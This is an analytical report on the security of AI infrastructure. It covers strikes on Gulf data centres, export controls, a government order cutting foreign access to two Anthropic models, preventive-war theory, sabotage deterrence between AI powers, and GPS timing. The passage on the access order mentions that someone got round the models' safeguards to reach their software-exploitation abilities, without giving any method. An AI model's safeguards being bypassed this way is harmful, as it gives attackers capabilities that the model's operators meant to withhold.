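*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to survive. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. In a statement quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS said most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

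Whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site on 1 March is still disputed. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate and was intended "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. AWS said a drone landed nearby, while *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. The drone may have narrowly missed the data centre or been aimed at something else. Fars's claim does not settle the question, because a government can gain by presenting accidental damage as deliberate. Iran's intent in the April strike is clearer. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

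The RUSI researchers think Iran very probably targeted the UAE sites deliberately, since its drones were accurate enough to hit buildings of that size. They doubt that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. They find it more plausible that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, warn companies that work with the US military, and disrupt daily life. An article republished by Georgia Tech offers a simpler explanation, that Iran may have hit the data centres because they were easy targets. They are large, fragile buildings without air defences, and Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries.

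Both sides carried out such attacks. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah.

### Civilian and military work in the same building

Armies increasingly rent computing from the same companies that serve banks and shops. The Pentagon has cloud contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. News organisations reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, during the strikes on Iran.

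Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may target a building only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these rules to the Gulf. A contract between Amazon and an army does not make a data centre a lawful target unless that particular building serves the army or is expected to. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Fars's explanation therefore counts against Iran, because it implies that Iran attacked the buildings to find out what they did and so did not know beforehand.

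No public evidence shows that any army used the three sites. US rules generally require the government's cloud data to stay inside the United States or on US bases. If the sites had no military use, present or planned, the strikes were unlawful.

Shared military and civilian use makes the judgement much harder. If 50 of a data centre's 1,000 servers help an army choose targets, the American and Israeli view is that the whole building becomes a military target, and that the attacker need not count damage to the other 950 servers when deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths in a hospital that loses its records, but not the inconvenience of losing a banking app.

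The attacker can rarely make this calculation well, because cloud companies don't publish what each building hosts and can move work between buildings within minutes. An AI-driven economy would make it harder, as more hospitals, water companies and ports would depend on servers that an army might also be using.

Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military computing separate from civilian computing. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained units that the military can place away from civilian servers. But Israel argues that only the big commercial clouds can provide some of the computing its forces need. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, though it also wants governments and operators to take precautions.

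The location of the servers can also widen a war. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that if an army runs its software in a neutral country, its enemy may feel compelled to strike there.

### Denial without force

A government that controls a supply chokepoint can close it by administrative order. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 it added a three-tier plan that would have given 18 close allies preferential access to computing power, capped access for most other countries, and allowed almost none to countries under arms embargoes. The plan would also have restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, before its main obligations took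 effect.

Chip controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The control now depends on who uses the chip as well as where it is. The user is harder to check than the location, since a customer can rent through a company registered elsewhere.

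The rule may still have a large effect. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access. Its existing models would keep working, so the harm would again be slower growth.

Withdrawing a model that people already use is much more abrupt. According to a reconstruction by Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The reported reason was that someone had found a way round the safeguards, which gave access to the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

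The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American users, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies that had built the models into their daily work were interrupted in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through other firms' cloud platforms also lost access.

A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

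By the chokepoint test, this was a serious disruption rather than a disaster. The order named one company, so customers could switch to a competitor, though they would have had to test the replacement and adapt their software. An order covering every American developer would have left them far fewer choices. Woodward and Rogoyski think the precedent will spread, citing reports that other leading developers have accepted that the government must approve customers for their most advanced systems.

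### The dilemma of states that depend on foreign AI

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Other countries have to depend on them in some way and can only choose how.

| Choice | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a leading foreign model | Pay for use | A foreign government can withdraw it within days |
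| Run an open-weight model at home | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Weaker than the best models, and still needs imported chips |
| Train a leading model at home | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres and staff | The cost keeps rising, and the chips are still imported |

The dilemma is most serious in cyber defence. A small country's electricity company might use a leading American AI model to find flaws in its control software. If the US government cuts off access, the company loses that help, but criminals with stolen accounts or open-weight models can keep attacking.

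Open-weight models are the most practical insurance, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers. But they are still weaker than the best closed models. On AISI's 32-step simulated company network, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten in July 2026, while the strongest closed models completed six or seven in ten. Defenders may not need the best model to review code or sort alerts, but they might need it to find flaws before attackers do. Open models could also become unavailable, since China might stop its companies from releasing the next generation and the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them.

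Almost no state can realistically build everything at home. About 70% of the national AI projects that one index tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The UAE has invested heavily and secured access to American chips, but it had to accept US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

The producers' power has limits too, since American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Even close allies did not want to depend on American goodwill, so Europe built its own system, Galileo. A threat to withdraw AI could likewise push customers to pay for a worse alternative. But Galileo took well over a decade to get working, and a country that depends on foreign AI could lose access many times in that period.

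### Moving, duplicating and hardening computing

The Gulf strikes are evidence that a handful of missiles or one government order could not bring down an AI-driven economy, even with so much computing in so few places. The strikes cut off an entire AWS region, but most customers resumed work elsewhere. AWS had 39 regions, only three of them in the Middle East. Chan found the early disruption localised and limited compared with the worldwide outages that software faults have caused.

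That evidence comes mostly from ordinary cloud services, such as websites and banking systems. Large AI systems need scarce chips, so there may be nowhere to move these systems if a data centre fails. If a site the size of New Carlisle failed, its customers would need more than a gigawatt of replacement equipment, which others would already be using.

If work is spread equally over n data centres and k of them fail, the others can carry the full load only if total capacity is at least n/(n − k) times what is normally needed. With three sites, surviving one loss takes 1.5 times the normal capacity, and surviving two takes three times. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at roughly $40 billion a gigawatt, so preparing for two losses would raise the cost of a one-gigawatt service from $40 billion to $120 billion. With ten smaller sites, surviving two losses would take only 1.25 times the normal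 capacity, or $50 billion. However, training the most capable models is easier at a single large site, which gives companies a reason not to spread out.

The distance between data-centre zones matters as much as their number. Zones within 100 km of each other protect well against a fire or flood, but one enemy can reach them all.

Moving work to a more distant data centre increases delay. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km a millisecond, so a data centre 5,000 km away adds at least 50 milliseconds to every round trip. An agent that checks invoices can tolerate this, but one that steadies a swinging container may not, so the port should keep a small computer on site for that task.

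Copying data is much cheaper than duplicating computing, but customers have to do it before a data centre fails. In 2021, without any enemy attack, a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Copying also adds a security risk, because every extra set of a leading model's weights is another that a spy can steal.

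Hardening means making a site more difficult to damage. Fences and guards keep out intruders but do not stop drones. An attacker can take a whole site offline without hitting the servers, by destroying some of the chillers that cool the building. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested that data centres in the Middle East may need missile defence. For a site like Colossus 2, 1% of the building cost would pay for $358 million of protection. Many smaller sites could not afford that, and a government short of interceptors would have to choose between protecting a data centre and protecting a city.

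The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rock would protect the servers well, but nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site would still have to release about a gigawatt of heat at the surface, through equipment that a drone could hit. Some companies want to put data centres in orbit instead, which has its own dangers.

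Laws that require data to stay in the country protect it from other governments' courts and export controls, but they also keep it within range of a neighbour's missiles and drones. Ukraine kept its digital public services running during Russian attacks by using cloud computing abroad. Estonia has a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that holds copies of essential state records under Estonian control. This is a sensible compromise for land registers and tax files, which fit on a modest number of servers. A government that relied on thousands of AI agents would also need chips abroad to run them, and a host country short of computing power might want those chips for itself.

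## Shifts in national power and the temptation to strike first

Two rival countries start with economies of equal size. One adopts AI widely and grows at 20% a year, while the other grows at 4%. After five years the first economy is about twice the size of the second, and after ten years about four times. The ratio after t years is (1.20/1.04)^t, so the faster country gains about 15% on its rival each year. If the slower country then adopts the same AI and also grows at 20%, the ratio stays constant from that point.

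The slower country can still match its rival's military budget by spending a larger share of its output.

| Years of unequal growth | Size of the faster economy relative to the slower | Share of output the slower country must spend to match a rival spending 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 8% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 35% |

A government could live with 4%, and with 8% if it were frightened enough. Few countries have reached 35% outside a major war.

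### Why output is not the same as military power

An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but a government would still have to build the factories, train the crews and settle thousands of small disputes between organisations with different goals. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. National power also depends on what a country produces, since doubling its output of software and films would not increase its capacity to build ships.

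Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between a country's wealth and its security. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet they make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is poorer. A rival's economic growth therefore threatens countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally much more directly than it threatens China, Russia or the United States.

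### Preventive war as a commitment problem

A state that expects to be weaker later may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. A pre-emptive strike is a response to an attack that seems about to begin, though writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably.

Fearon explained the logic in a 1995 article, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006. War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the disputed goods would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. But when power is shifting, a commitment problem may prevent such a deal from lasting. The rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but no court can enforce the promise, and both sides know that state will have a reason to break it.

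A simple model shows when a declining state does better by fighting now than by waiting. Two states dispute benefits, such as control of territory and trade routes, worth N this year and a total of L in all later years. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, but a war next year with a lower probability, q. The winner takes all the benefits, and war causes the declining state losses worth c. If the two settle peacefully next year, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning.

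By fighting now, the declining state can expect p(N + L) − c. By waiting, it can get at most N + qL, because its rival cannot offer more than the whole of this year's benefits. Fighting is better when

(p − q)L > (1 − p)N + c.

The left side is what the state loses by becoming weaker. The right side is the most its rival can add to this year's share to keep the peace, plus the cost of war.

Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 10 this year (N) and 90 afterward (L), war costs the declining state 15 (c), and its chance of winning falls from 60% to 20% within the year. Fighting now is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 10 + 18 = 28, even if it receives all of this year's benefits, so it attacks. A permanent even split would have given each side 50, which is better than war for both, since the rising state can expect only 25 from fighting if the war also costs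 it 15. The split fails because a year later the rising state could demand 80% of everything that remained.

The incentive to strike first depends on how fast the state's power declines. If its chance of winning falls only from 60% to 57% in the year, waiting is worth up to 61. Even if fighting were its best option the following year, the state would still get about 46 by waiting, slightly more than the 45 it gets by fighting now, and it could then decide again. A slow decline lets the rivals adjust their bargain every year.

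The model assumes that leaders know p and q, but real leaders have to guess. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that what leaders believe about a rival's AI will matter more than the truth about it.

### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine two nations, one of which leads in AI. The leader can race ahead or sign an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other nation is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. Their choices depend on how AI's abilities change as computing power and other resources increase.

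If the gains are gradual, the weaker nation has little reason to attack, because it would lose by fighting and can bear the consequences of waiting. The fall from 60% to 57% is a similar case.

If the gains are abrupt, the leader might cross a threshold that quickly gives it a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist its demands. The weaker nation may then expect to suffer more from waiting than from a war, as in the fall from 60% to 20%. Whether or not the gains are abrupt, the leader wants to keep its lead because AI is useful in peacetime, so its government would find it hard to win domestic support for an agreement to stay level.

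The third case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields and ordinary elsewhere. The paper's example is cyber security, and it has become a stronger example since GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest network, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. But Pruet and colleagues do not work out how a weaker nation should respond to a narrow advance. The answer probably depends on whether the nation has an alternative to whatever the advance defeats. A country can still fly its aircraft if it loses a computer network for a week, but it has far more to fear from an advance against the one kind of weapon it relies on to deter an attack.

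Better planning could produce another sudden jump in military power. Some military moves look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later, as when an army reorganises its supply lines and finds weeks afterwards that it has exposed them. If one side can reliably look eight steps ahead and the other only six, the first can set seven-step traps that the second cannot see. A small improvement in planning would then make a new class of operations possible. Such traps work well in chess, where both players see the board, but in war missing information limits how far anyone can look ahead. Fearon doubts that any AI could predict the outcome of such complex events.

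Other contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about whether slower progress is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what a rival has, and that a faster and more open race could reduce it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's worry appears in the model as bad guesses of q, but the model leaves out the accidents that worry Brundage. Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being open, which seems unlikely when each side fears sabotage.

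### Submarines that science overtakes

Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them, and so cannot destroy them before they fire back. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class submarines. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) reports that work on the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century.

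Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made research on undersea sensors advance ten times as fast. Researchers would make 60 years' worth of ordinary progress by 2036 and a century's worth by 2040. The deterrent would be out of date before the last of the twelve submarines began its first deployment.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, and the paper contains no estimate of how likely it is. There is some reason to take it seriously. Detectors made with superconductors can sense the slight magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the detectors practical at sea. Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

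Generous and colleagues show that AI has already produced jumps of this size elsewhere. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, scientists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known protein structures, whereas navies keep their submarine data secret. A new sensor also has to pass sea trials before anyone builds it in large numbers. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they are not two independent judgements.

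A government that saw such sensors coming would have several years to respond. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Generous and colleagues would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they admit this might start an arms race. The danger would come if the sensors arrived before the alternatives. A leader who believed the country's submarines would be visible in a year, with nothing ready to replace them, would be close to the case in which fighting is better than waiting.

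### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could prevent a bid for decisive advantage through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the bid. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The paper calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

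The argument is strongest in the version that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, wrote in reply to critics. It runs as follows:

1. A state that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems could turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage. It could also lose control of the result, which would endanger its rivals as well.
2. No promise of restraint would reassure those rivals. Russia would not rely on an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.
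3. Rivals can act without starting a full war. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are difficult to put underground. Security at most developers is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.
4. States will therefore consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They will be safer if they make the threat openly, act in small steps and agree on inspections than if they act in a panic.

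The second premise restates the commitment problem, and the third offers a way around it. In the numerical example, sabotage has an expected value of 55 for the declining state if it keeps the state's chance of winning at 60% and brings losses of 5, compared with 45 for war and 28 for waiting. A leader who expects to lose the project to sabotage may decide not to race for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing for superintelligence. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the danger would vanish if nobody discussed sabotage, but it does not show that openly threatening sabotage reduces the danger. That depends on whether states can see each other's progress, stop it and keep the conflict limited.

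### Whether progress is visible

Spies and satellites can count data centres and chips, but satellite images don't reveal better training methods. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because DeepSeek had built it with much less money and equipment than leading American models needed. Arnold fears that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or that it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly.

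False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If a bid for dominance happens in one year out of twenty, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of these bids but raises an alarm in 10% of the other years, only about a third of its alarms are genuine.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to notice. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line, the point at which a state would act. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

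Intelligence agencies would probably struggle to measure how much AI had sped up a foreign company's AI research. When METR inspected Anthropic's research with the company's cooperation, it still could not say precisely how much faster progress had become. A foreign agency would usually have much less information. Fully automated research might be easier to recognise than a doubling of pace, but companies are likely to approach it in small steps.

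Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, points out that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could detect these activities more easily, but restricting them would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

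### Whether sabotage works

Sabotage is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a team that discovers tampering can go back to an earlier version. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Attackers targeting AI chips would face different types of hardware with several owners, who could switch the machines off once they noticed the attack. In the two war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but not stopping them.

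Missiles would do more damage, as the strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker would need to hit fewer, though, if only a few giant sites can train the leading models.

Sabotage that only delays a rival can still be enough, since a rival that is eight months ahead loses its lead if it is set back eight months. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. In their view, MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can check each other's AI by more reliable means. The case for sabotage therefore depends on what governments do with that time. Without an agreement, the state that was falling behind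 would face the same choice again when the delay ended, against a rival that had learned to protect its data centres.

### Whether escalation stays limited

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps an attacker could take, from least to most severe: cyberattacks, deniable sabotage of cables and power connections, the assassination of researchers, conventional missiles, nuclear strikes on AI sites, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this kind of gradual escalation useful because each small step warns the other side and gives it a chance to back down.

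Mazarr thinks the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be very dangerous, because each government would watch the other's research with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by relying on a first strike that would succeed. Nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail because the victim could always retaliate.

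Delaney tries to put odds on the outcome, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker:

- a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence
- a 60% chance that, if so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

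Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and the steps are not independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. But they show that a threat that works more often than not could still lead to a serious war.

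An AI-driven economy would make it harder to keep sabotage limited. When a data centre serves only an experimental project, rivals can damage it without hurting many people. Once ports, banks and hospitals run on the same machines, the victim may treat sabotage as an attack on the whole country. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) should want AI data centres built away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. But companies have a commercial reason to use the same chips for research and paying customers.

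Some of MAIM's critics would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse and protect its AI systems and keep up with its rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. This approach conflicts directly with MAIM, which treats some kinds of protection as a provocation. Well-protected AI would probably be safer in the long run, but the change is risky because a rival that sees new bunkers being built may conclude that this is its last chance to attack.

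### Slow diffusion, imitation, nuclear weapons and trade

The shift in power may never be sudden enough to justify a war. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to invent it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition in much the same way and do not expect sudden defeat. This is good evidence that an early attack is unlikely, though it would count for less if automated research sped up sharply and Chinese leaders changed their minds.

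Fast imitation also narrows the gap. If an economy grows 20% a year with AI and 4% without it, adopting AI eight months late lowers a country's output by about 10% relative to its rival's, which is far too little to fight over. A country that can copy or steal its rival's models may prefer that to fighting. But it needs chips to run them, and export controls could leave it with too few to use the models widely.

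But imitation also gives the leader a reason to strike. In the theory's terms, a state with the only advanced AI is the declining state, because its advantage will shrink as others catch up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war low in all of them. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. It is somewhat reassuring that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

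Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage over a great power. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. If each of 100 launchers had a 99% chance of being destroyed, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one survived would still be 63%. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so even a superintelligent adviser could not be confident in it. Missile defence would not make the attacker safe either, since a desperate state could smuggle a bomb in by lorry or ship.

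Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, through weapons nobody has yet thought of. Nobody can rule that out. Fearon objects that it becomes hard to discuss policy sensibly if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. The only rational course would then be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere at once, by force if need be. The more practical worry is that leaders might believe in such a weapon. If a first strike became more likely to succeed, a frightened government could also put its missiles on higher alert, which would raise the risk of war by mistake even if nobody planned an attack.

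Nuclear weapons also make preventive strikes less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to respond with. If the losses from war in the numerical example rise from 15 to 60, fighting is worth nothing and waiting is worth up to 28.

Trade also discourages war, though less strongly. Delaney notes that even a dominant United States might lose more than it gained by confronting China, because it would give up trade and divert resources from rapid growth at home. A war over Taiwan could also deprive both sides of their best chips. But trade restrains a government only while that government expects it to continue. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. Similarly, a country that expects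 to lose access to chips whatever it does has less reason to avoid war.

### Job losses, unrest and resolve

Mass job loss could weaken a state from within even while its output was rising. If a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages and total wages fall by 20%, it loses a tenth of its revenue just as more people need support. It could tax the profits of AI companies instead, but those companies have money to fight the tax and may be able to move their profits abroad. Foreign governments could also use AI to spread propaganda among people who already distrust their leaders. Fearon considers such subversion a more likely danger of AGI than conquest.

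The evidence that job losses would lead to violence is thin. Pruet and colleagues call employment shocks a well-studied source of disruption and cite research on economic shocks and civil conflict. But the best-known study they cite covers African countries that depended heavily on farming, so it is a weak guide to what unemployed office workers would do in a rich country. CSIS found in 2026 that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had stayed stable.

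A government that fears unrest at home may back down in a crisis with another nuclear power because it cannot ask the public for more sacrifice, or it may stand firm because it cannot let itself look weak. Its rival has to guess which, and a wrong guess is dangerous when the outcome depends on which side will accept more risk.

Governments could slow the adoption of AI to give workers time to find other jobs. In the opening example, each year of growth at 4% instead of 20% would reduce a country's output by about 13% relative to a rival that did not slow down. A government confident of its security might accept that for a few years, but one that already feared its rival would find it much harder to slow down for its workers' sake.

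## Space: dependence on satellites and the plan to compute in orbit

Many banks, power companies and mobile networks set their clocks by satellite, though they rarely own one. Armies use satellites to steer drones. Several companies now want to put AI data centres in orbit, which would add computers that run AI agents to the satellites that economies already use.

### How satellites supply the time

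A navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the ground notes when the signal arrives and works out the distance from the delay, since light travels about 30 cm in a billionth of a second. But the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which distorts every distance by the same amount:

measured distance = true distance + c × b,

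where c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs signals from four satellites. Solving the four equations gives its position and also the correct time, usually to well within a microsecond (a millionth of a second). A receiver that already knows its position needs only one satellite to get the time.

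| User | What the time is for | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Comparing the electrical wave at distant points, to spot instability early | About 1 microsecond |
| 5G mobile networks | Making neighbouring masts take turns to send and receive on the same frequency | About 1.5 microseconds |
| High-speed traders in Europe | Stamping orders so that regulators can put them in sequence | 100 microseconds |

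If the signal disappeared, a mobile network would begin to interfere with itself. A power grid would keep running, because its generators synchronize with one another electrically, but its operators would lose some of their early warning. Stock markets could keep trading, but investigators of another flash crash would struggle to work out which buy or sell order came first.

### Jamming and spoofing

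GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and their signals reach the ground with less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt. A small jammer can drown them out over several kilometres by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The receiver then loses its position fix and usually raises an alarm.

Spoofing is harder to notice. The attacker broadcasts an imitation of the satellite signals, aligned with the real ones but slightly stronger. Once the receiver locks on to the imitation, the attacker gradually shifts the false signals, and the receiver reports the wrong time or position while appearing to work normally. Spoofing therefore lengthens N, the term used earlier, in discussing accidents at machine speed, for the time people need to notice that something is wrong.

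In January 2016, the US Air Force accidentally caused much the same effect as a spoofing attack. While retiring an old GPS satellite, it uploaded faulty data, and about 15 satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 microseconds, nearly nine times the error a 5G network can tolerate. Navigation was unaffected, but telecoms equipment in several countries raised alarms for about half a day.

### Backup clocks and ground signals

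The usual backup is a better clock on site, which keeps time by itself after the signal is lost. How long it lasts depends on how steadily it runs:

| Clock error | Drift in a day | Time until it is wrong by 1.5 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10 billion | 8.6 microseconds | About 4 hours |
| 1 part in 100 billion | 0.86 microseconds | About 42 hours |
| 1 part in a trillion | 0.086 microseconds | About 17 days |

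A mobile operator with thousands of masts has an obvious reason to buy cheaper clocks, which can keep accurate time through brief jamming of satellite signals but not through the long disruption a war could bring.

Like GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou broadcast the time. A receiver that uses several systems can survive the failure of one, but all four use similar frequencies, so one jammer can block them all. Ground-based signals are a more independent backup. National laboratories can send the time through optical fibre, and eLoran, a modern version of a wartime navigation system, uses powerful low-frequency transmitters that are very hard to jam. The United States switched off its older Loran stations in 2010, while China has kept and expanded its own network.

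Satellite positioning is harder to back up than satellite timing. If the signals fail, an on-site clock can keep a phone mast synchronised for a weekend, but the driverless vehicles in the automated port would have to stop almost at once unless they could also navigate by cameras, radio beacons or markers in the ground.

### What an outage would cost

In a 2019 study for the US standards agency NIST, the research institute RTI International estimated that a 30-day loss of GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, or roughly $1.5 billion a day if it happened during planting season. Telecoms and shipping accounted for about two-thirds of the lower figure. Estimated losses were almost zero for finance and very small for electricity, because RTI expected their backup clocks to work.

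In 2023 the consultancy London Economics estimated that a seven-day outage would cost Britain £7.6 billion. That is about 15% of what the country produces in a week, whereas RTI's lower figure is about 1.7% of American output over the same period. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted, since Britain is unlikely to be nine times more dependent on satellites. For example, London Economics put a value on slower ambulances and longer car journeys, and RTI left out several uses.

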